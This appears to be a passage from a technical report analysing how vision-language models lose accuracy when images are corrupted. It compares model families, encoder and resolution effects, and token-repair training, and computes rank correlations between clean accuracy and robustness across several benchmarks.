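Saxena and colleagues describe each model family as having its own pattern of weaknesses. The MMMU-Pro evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. Their summary lists elastic distortion as the most harmful corruption for all three Qwen3-VL models and zoom blur for all three InternVL3.5 models. But in each Qwen3-VL model, another corruption is exactly as harmful as elastic distortion, and in InternVL3.5-14B, zoom blur is only about two questions ahead of the next two corruptions.

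A family's advantage on photographs may also disappear on other kinds of image, so neither Qwen nor InternVL is the safer choice for all of them. In OCR-Robust, Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3.5-4B have similar clean accuracy on charts, but at their worst InternVL keeps 64.7% of that accuracy and Qwen 55.5%. The two families' 8B models are equal.

### What might cause the differences

If all sizes in a family share one vision encoder, a larger version has a bigger language model but works from the same damaged vectors. This would explain why size has so little effect on retention, and why pixelation harms the three InternVL3.5 models equally. But neither VLM-RobustBench nor OCR-Robust lists the encoder used at each size, so their results can't confirm this.

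How the image encoder is trained can greatly affect a model's robustness to attacks. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* reports replacing the encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B and retraining the model in the usual way. With the standard CLIP encoder, the model averaged 54.6% on four clean question sets and 0% under the strongest attack. With an encoder of the same size trained on attacked images and their captions, it averaged 51.9% on the clean sets and 25.9% under the attack.

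The second encoder's advantage may not extend to blurred or noisy photographs, because ordinary noise is much easier to withstand than an attack. In the same study, adding random noise to clean images left the standard model's performance largely intact.

How a model handles resolution may matter as much as its encoder. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (Parikh, Fein-Ashley and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same corrupted images. The two models have similar clean accuracy on GQA and on POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is in the picture. The table shows their drops at the highest severity.

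| Corruption group | GQA, LLaVA | GQA, Qwen | POPE, LLaVA | POPE, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 61.9% | 60.2% | 87.0% | 87.2% |
| Noise | 4.5 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 14.3 |
| Blur | 5.5 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 11.5 |
| Weather | 2.9 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Digital | 3.5 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 9.7 |

Qwen loses more than LLaVA in every row, and the gap is widest under noise. A likely reason is that LLaVA's resizing removes much of the noise, while Qwen adapts to the image's resolution and keeps more of the original pixels. Shrinking the noisy images to LLaVA's input size before giving them to Qwen would test this. The training could also be the cause, since Parikh and colleagues had trained Qwen further on LLaVA's instruction data.

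High resolution still helps with reading text, as long as the corruption leaves the text legible. On clean TextVQA images, Qwen scores 81.8% and LLaVA 46.1%. Qwen keeps most of its lead under strong weather effects (70.9% against 38.1%) but loses it under strong noise (34.1% against 35.0%).

The Qwen results also show that a model's family is a poor guide to its robustness. On MMBench, this Qwen2.5-VL model loses 28 points under the strongest noise, while the newer Qwen3-VL models lose about 5 under strong shot noise. The tests use different kinds and strengths of noise, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference is too large to assume that one version is as robust as another.

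### Training models to repair damaged tokens

Parikh and colleagues' main experiment tests whether training can make a model more robust without changing its encoder. During training, they add noise to about 10% of the image tokens and hide another 2%. A small extra network learns to reconstruct the encoder's original vectors from a layer halfway through the language model, which requires the language model to preserve and repair visual information. The extra network isn't used after training, so answers take no longer to produce.

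Each model was compared with a copy that had the same training except for this exercise. The table averages scores across ten question sets and the four corruption groups at the highest severity. It leaves out MME, which uses a different scale.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, ordinary training | 52.5% | 46.3% | 6.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, repair training | 53.4% | 48.6% | 4.7 |
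| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary training | 75.9% | 56.0% | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, repair training | 77.7% | 59.0% | 18.8 |

The exercise improves accuracy on all of these question sets under all four groups of corruption. Part of the improvement also appears on clean images, but the accuracy lost to corruption shrinks too, by almost a quarter in LLaVA and about 6% in Qwen. Because the encoder stayed the same, these gains must come from the rest of the model. Differences between families could therefore also come from how the language model was trained, even where the encoders are identical.

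The method also helps with a kind of damage it wasn't trained on, since the training altered tokens inside the model and the test altered pixels. But it removes only a small part of Qwen's loss. Under strong blur, Qwen's score for reading text on OCRBench falls from 82.3% to 19.9% with ordinary training, and repair training raises the blurred score only to 22.3%. Blur this strong probably makes most of the letters unreadable, leaving the language model little to repair.

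## Whether robustness follows general capability

The model with the highest accuracy on clean images usually also has the highest accuracy on corrupted ones. Whether it loses less accuracy is a separate matter, and the experiments disagree about it. Sui and colleagues conclude that more accurate models are more fragile, while in OCR-Robust the most accurate models on documents are among the most robust. Part of the conflict disappears once three questions are kept apart:

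- Does the best model on clean images stay best on corrupted ones?
- Does it lose fewer percentage points?
- Does it keep a larger share of its accuracy?

The answers can differ for the same model, which may lose more than its rivals and still finish ahead of them.

*MultiBench* (2021), a benchmark of older methods for combining images, text, sound and other data, found that more accurate methods tended to stay slightly ahead on imperfect inputs. But after allowing for their higher starting point, their accuracy fell slightly faster.

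A rank correlation can address each question. It orders the models by clean accuracy and again by another measure, and takes the difference d between each model's two positions. For n models without ties,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

A value of 1 means that the two orders are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. The correlations in this section were calculated for this report from published tables and do not appear in the papers. They should be read cautiously because the samples are small. With 13 unrelated models, a correlation above 0.56 or below −0.56 occurs by chance about one time in 20. With nine models, the threshold is about 0.70 in either direction.

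### How Bench-C selects its questions

Sui and colleagues introduce Bench-C in *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs*. They argue that most questions in ordinary question sets can't separate robust models from fragile ones, because models give the same answer however badly the image is corrupted.

To find more informative questions, the team ran three small models (MoonDream2, InternVL3-1B and Ovis2-1B) on 4,000 candidates under 19 corruptions at five severities. The corruptions are the 15 from ImageNet-C plus Gaussian blur, speckle noise, spatter and a change of saturation. For each corruption, the team measured how mixed a model's five answers were:

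inconsistency = (1 − sum of the squared share of each option) / (1 − 1/K)

K is the number of options. On a four-option question, a model that answers A at every severity scores 0. One that answers A three times and B twice scores (1 − 0.36 − 0.16) / 0.75 = 0.64.

The team averaged this figure over the small models and corruptions, and discarded questions that scored zero. It then added a term favouring questions unlike those already chosen, and kept the 849 questions with above-average totals. Web pages, maps and charts are among the most common categories, so Bench-C leans towards images with fine detail.

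The published drops are averages weighted by each question's inconsistency score, so the questions with the least stable answers count most. The drops are therefore probably larger than unweighted averages would be.

### Thirteen models on Bench-C

The table lists the 13 open-weight models in order of clean accuracy. Accuracy on corrupted images is clean accuracy minus the published drop, and is approximate because the clean scores appear to be unweighted. The next-to-last column assumes that guessing gives 25% accuracy.

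| Model | Clean accuracy | Drop in points | Corrupted accuracy | Share of clean accuracy lost | Share of above-chance accuracy lost | Bench-C score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3-Chat | 35.2% | 4.1 | 31.1% | 12% | 40% | −0.059 |
| Monkey-Chat | 41.7% | 5.2 | 36.5% | 12% | 31% | −0.076 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.8% | 6.1 | 36.7% | 14% | 34% | −0.077 |
| Falcon2-VLM | 44.1% | 4.0 | 40.1% | 9% | 21% | −0.067 |
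| Eagle-X5 | 45.1% | 6.9 | 38.2% | 15% | 34% | −0.085 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 46.5% | 4.9 | 41.6% | 11% | 23% | −0.059 |
| Idefics3 | 56.1% | 9.4 | 46.7% | 17% | 30% | −0.110 |
| Molmo | 56.5% | 7.2 | 49.3% | 13% | 23% | −0.088 |
| SAIL-VL-1.6 | 58.0% | 6.3 | 51.7% | 11% | 19% | −0.082 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 59.4% | 8.9 | 50.5% | 15% | 26% | −0.093 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 60.4% | 9.8 | 50.6% | 16% | 28% | −0.109 |
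| Kimi-VL | 63.0% | 9.6 | 53.4% | 15% | 25% | −0.105 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.7% | 11.5 | 55.2% | 17% | 28% | −0.129 |

Clean and corrupted accuracy have a rank correlation of 0.98. Qwen2.5-VL ranks first on both, and only closely ranked models change places, as when SAIL-VL-1.6 overtakes DeepSeek-VL2-Small and Phi-4-Multimodal. The rankings change little largely because clean accuracy varies by more than 31 points between models, while the drop from corruption varies by less than 8.

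Models that are more accurate on clean images tend to lose more points when the images are corrupted. The rank correlation between clean accuracy and the drop is 0.86 (the squared rank differences add up to 52, and 1 − 6 × 52 / 2,184 = 0.86). This is weak evidence that stronger models are more fragile, because they have more points to lose.

The share of clean accuracy lost is a fairer test. Models with higher clean accuracy tend to lose a larger share of it, but the correlation, 0.55, is just short of statistical significance. Sui and colleagues suggest that strong models depend on fine visual detail, which corruption destroys, while weaker ones rely on coarse features that survive.

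Floor effects offer a simpler explanation. Emu3-Chat scores only about 10 points above guessing on clean images, so it can't lose much. When losses are measured as a share of above-chance accuracy, it loses more than any other model, and the correlation across all 13 models changes sign, to −0.45. Without Emu3-Chat, the correlation weakens to −0.30, so these results don't show that capable models are more robust either. A straight line fitted to the drops reaches zero at a clean accuracy of about 19%, not far from the 25% expected from guessing. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if every model lost about a quarter of its above-chance accuracy, regardless of capability.

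Models with similar clean accuracy can differ a good deal in how much accuracy they lose when images are corrupted. Idefics3 loses 9.4 points and SAIL-VL-1.6 loses 6.3, although SAIL starts 2 points higher. Falcon2-VLM loses 4.0 and Eagle-X5 loses 6.9. Sui and colleagues suggest that Falcon2's high-resolution encoding lets it fall back on coarser features when fine ones disappear, but they didn't test this.

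### What the Bench-C score adds

Accuracy changes only when an answer changes. The Bench-C score, which its makers call the Robustness Alignment Score, also uses the probability that the model gives to each option. It combines two quantities:

- Uncertainty is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one option and 1 when it gives every option the same probability.
- Calibration error is the gap between the model's confidence in its chosen option and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

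For each question, the score is

score = −(change in calibration error) − overconfidence penalty − hesitation penalty

The overconfidence penalty applies when calibration error rises and uncertainty falls, and the hesitation penalty applies when the reverse happens. Each penalty is the product of the two changes. Suppose a model picks the right answer with 90% confidence on the clean image and 60% on the corrupted one. Its accuracy hasn't changed, but its calibration error has risen from 0.1 to 0.4, so it scores −0.3.

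Across all 13 models, the rankings by score and by drop in accuracy have a correlation of 0.96, although Sui and colleagues describe the two measures as not highly consistent. Falcon2-VLM, for example, has a smaller drop than mPLUG-Owl3 but a worse score. The rankings are similar partly because many of the models are almost always confident. When confidence is close to 100%, calibration error is close to 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so its average is nearly the error rate. Gemma 3 answers 57.2% of the clean questions wrongly and has an average calibration error of 0.567. The score therefore has much the same bias against strong models as the drop.

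It can also give a worse score to a model that rightly becomes less confident as its accuracy falls. A model that is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident has an average calibration error of 0.18. If image corruption lowers both figures to 70%, its confidence still matches its accuracy, but its average calibration error rises to 0.42.

The paper reports that the mildest severity raised accuracy in 28 of 247 combinations of model and corruption, and that the score was still negative in all 28. Sui and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's predictions had got worse despite the higher accuracy. The accuracy gains were small, at most 11 of 849 questions, but in five of the 28 cases uncertainty and calibration error had both improved on average. The penalties can only subtract, so small random changes in the probabilities push the average score below zero, and a slightly negative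 score is therefore weak evidence that the predictions got worse.

### Six question sets compared

The table gives the same three correlations for other experiments. A positive value in the last column means that models with higher clean accuracy tend to keep a larger share of it when images are corrupted. The OCR-Robust rows use each model's most harmful setting and leave out the two pipelines that work from transcripts. The MMBench and MMMU-Pro rows cover the nine models in VLM-RobustBench that reply with a single letter.

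| Question set | Models | Clean and corrupted accuracy | Clean accuracy and size of drop | Clean accuracy and retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench-C | 13 | 0.98 | 0.86 | −0.55 |
| MMBench | 9 | 0.85 | −0.51 | 0.51 |
| MMMU-Pro | 9 | 0.88 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| SCEval, heavy image noise | 14 | 0.90 | −0.37 | 0.59 |
| OCR-Robust, documents and scene text | 16 | 0.99 | −0.23 | 0.77 |
| OCR-Robust, charts, tables and geometry | 16 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

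The correlations in the first column are high for all six question sets. In five of them, the most accurate model on clean images is also the most accurate on corrupted ones. The exception is the chart set, where Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking has the highest clean accuracy but falls to fourth in the worst case, behind GPT-5.2 and both versions of Gemini-3-Flash. The correlations in the other two columns are positive for some question sets and negative for others.

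Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced SCEval in *Modality Fault Lines*. They tested multimodal models that also accept sound on 273 multiple-choice questions, each with text, a sound recording, and a picture or video. The results exclude corrupted pictures and recordings that human checkers could no longer interpret. Of the seven visual corruptions, only noise hurt performance much at the highest severity.

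The proprietary models in SCEval, all versions of Gemini, score between 75% and 84% on clean inputs, and the other models score between 64% and 75%. Heavy image noise lowers scores by almost the same amount in both groups, an average of 11.6 points for the Gemini models and 11.3 for the others. Kang and colleagues conclude that the groups are about equally robust to the most harmful corruptions. This is true of the loss in points, but the Gemini models lose a smaller share of their clean scores because they start higher.

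Losses also vary widely within each group, which the averages don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model, loses 10.6 points, and Gemini 3.5 Flash loses 15.6. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus loses only 3.3, less than any Gemini model, although its accuracy on clean images is about 10 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. These results are only partly comparable with the others, because a model could still use the undamaged text and sound.

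### Why the results disagree

The two negative retention values come from Bench-C and MMMU-Pro, where the weakest models score close to a floor. The floor hardly matters on MMBench because its answers depend much more on the image, and the more accurate models tend to keep more of their scores there. OCR-Robust mostly requires written answers, which are hard to guess.

Even after correcting for the floor, the relative corruption errors that Saxena and colleagues report rise with clean accuracy on MMMU-Pro (a correlation of 0.60). On MMBench, they fall as clean accuracy rises (−0.54). With only nine models, either correlation could be due to chance.

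Bench-C's choice of questions probably strengthens its floor effect. It selects questions on which small models keep changing their answers, and other weak models are likely to guess at these even on clean images. A strong model can answer them correctly on clean images and then get them wrong when the images are blurred. An unselected set would include more questions that weak models answer reliably on clean images, so corruption could lower weak models' scores too.

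In OCR-Robust, Cheng and colleagues conclude that higher capability doesn't guarantee higher robustness. That holds for charts, where the correlation between clean accuracy and worst-case retention is only 0.20, but this low figure is largely due to two of the 16 models. The thinking versions of Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B have the two highest clean accuracies on charts but are among the four models with the lowest worst-case retention. Without them, the correlation is 0.63. There is no good reason to exclude them, since they are the sort of capable model the question is about. But the result is fragile because it depends on two closely related models.

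Thinking probably improves how a model uses the values it reads from a chart more than how well it reads them. It lets the model answer questions that need several correct readings, which are the questions it most easily gets wrong when a corruption makes one label illegible. On documents, the same two models are among the more robust.

In the OCR-Robust results, by contrast, the correlation with worst-case retention is still 0.77 on documents and 0.09 on charts when only the 12 open-weight models are included, so the proprietary models don't explain the results.

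The correlation is only somewhat lower with average retention than with worst-case retention. It falls from 0.77 to 0.66 on documents and from 0.20 to 0.00 on charts. Much of the drop on documents comes from GPT-5.2, which has the fifth-highest clean accuracy but the second-lowest average retention.

### Clean accuracy and general capability

All these correlations use clean accuracy on the same questions used to measure the loss, so lucky guesses on clean images can distort them. Clean accuracy on one question set is also a narrow measure of capability, since a model could be excellent at charts and ordinary at everything else.

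In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use a broader method to test how closely safety benchmarks track general capability. They collected language models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and extracted the single component along which the models differ most, which explains about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. Each model's position along this component is its capabilities score. They then computed the rank correlation between this score and results on various safety benchmarks. They treat correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks have an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

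Ren and colleagues are concerned that a benchmark presented as a measure of safety may mostly measure capability, so that any stronger model appears safer. Accuracy on corrupted images may have the same problem, because its correlation with clean accuracy is at least 0.85 in all six question sets. A higher score could simply mean that the model has become better at answering questions. Ren and colleagues also caution that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, which applies to retention on charts.

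None of the corruption experiments described here compares retention with a broad capabilities score. A rough substitute is to take clean accuracy from one question set and retention from another, which also removes the effect of lucky clean answers:

| Clean accuracy on | Retention on | Correlation | Correlation when both use the second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCR-Robust charts | OCR-Robust documents | 0.63 | 0.77 |
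| OCR-Robust documents | OCR-Robust charts | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| MMMU-Pro | MMBench | −0.43 | 0.51 |
| MMBench | MMMU-Pro | 0.14 | −0.60 |

Both correlations stay positive for OCR-Robust, so models that are good at one kind of text-heavy image tend to keep more of their accuracy on the other, though less reliably on charts. In VLM-RobustBench, both correlations change sign. The nine models are too few and too similar for their correlations to mean much, especially on MMBench, where the best and worst clean scores are only about 5 points apart. The answers that Kim and Moon are releasing would allow a better test, with capability measured on separate benchmarks.

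Erol says that robustness correlated only weakly with accuracy on MMRobustBench, a benchmark with 14 visual corruptions and seven question sets. The result can't be checked, because Erol cites T. Li and colleagues, 2024, without an identifying number, and searches for the benchmark's name and description turn up no such paper. Erol also doesn't say how the benchmark measured robustness. A weak correlation would be surprising if the measure was accuracy on corrupted images, but ordinary if it was retention.
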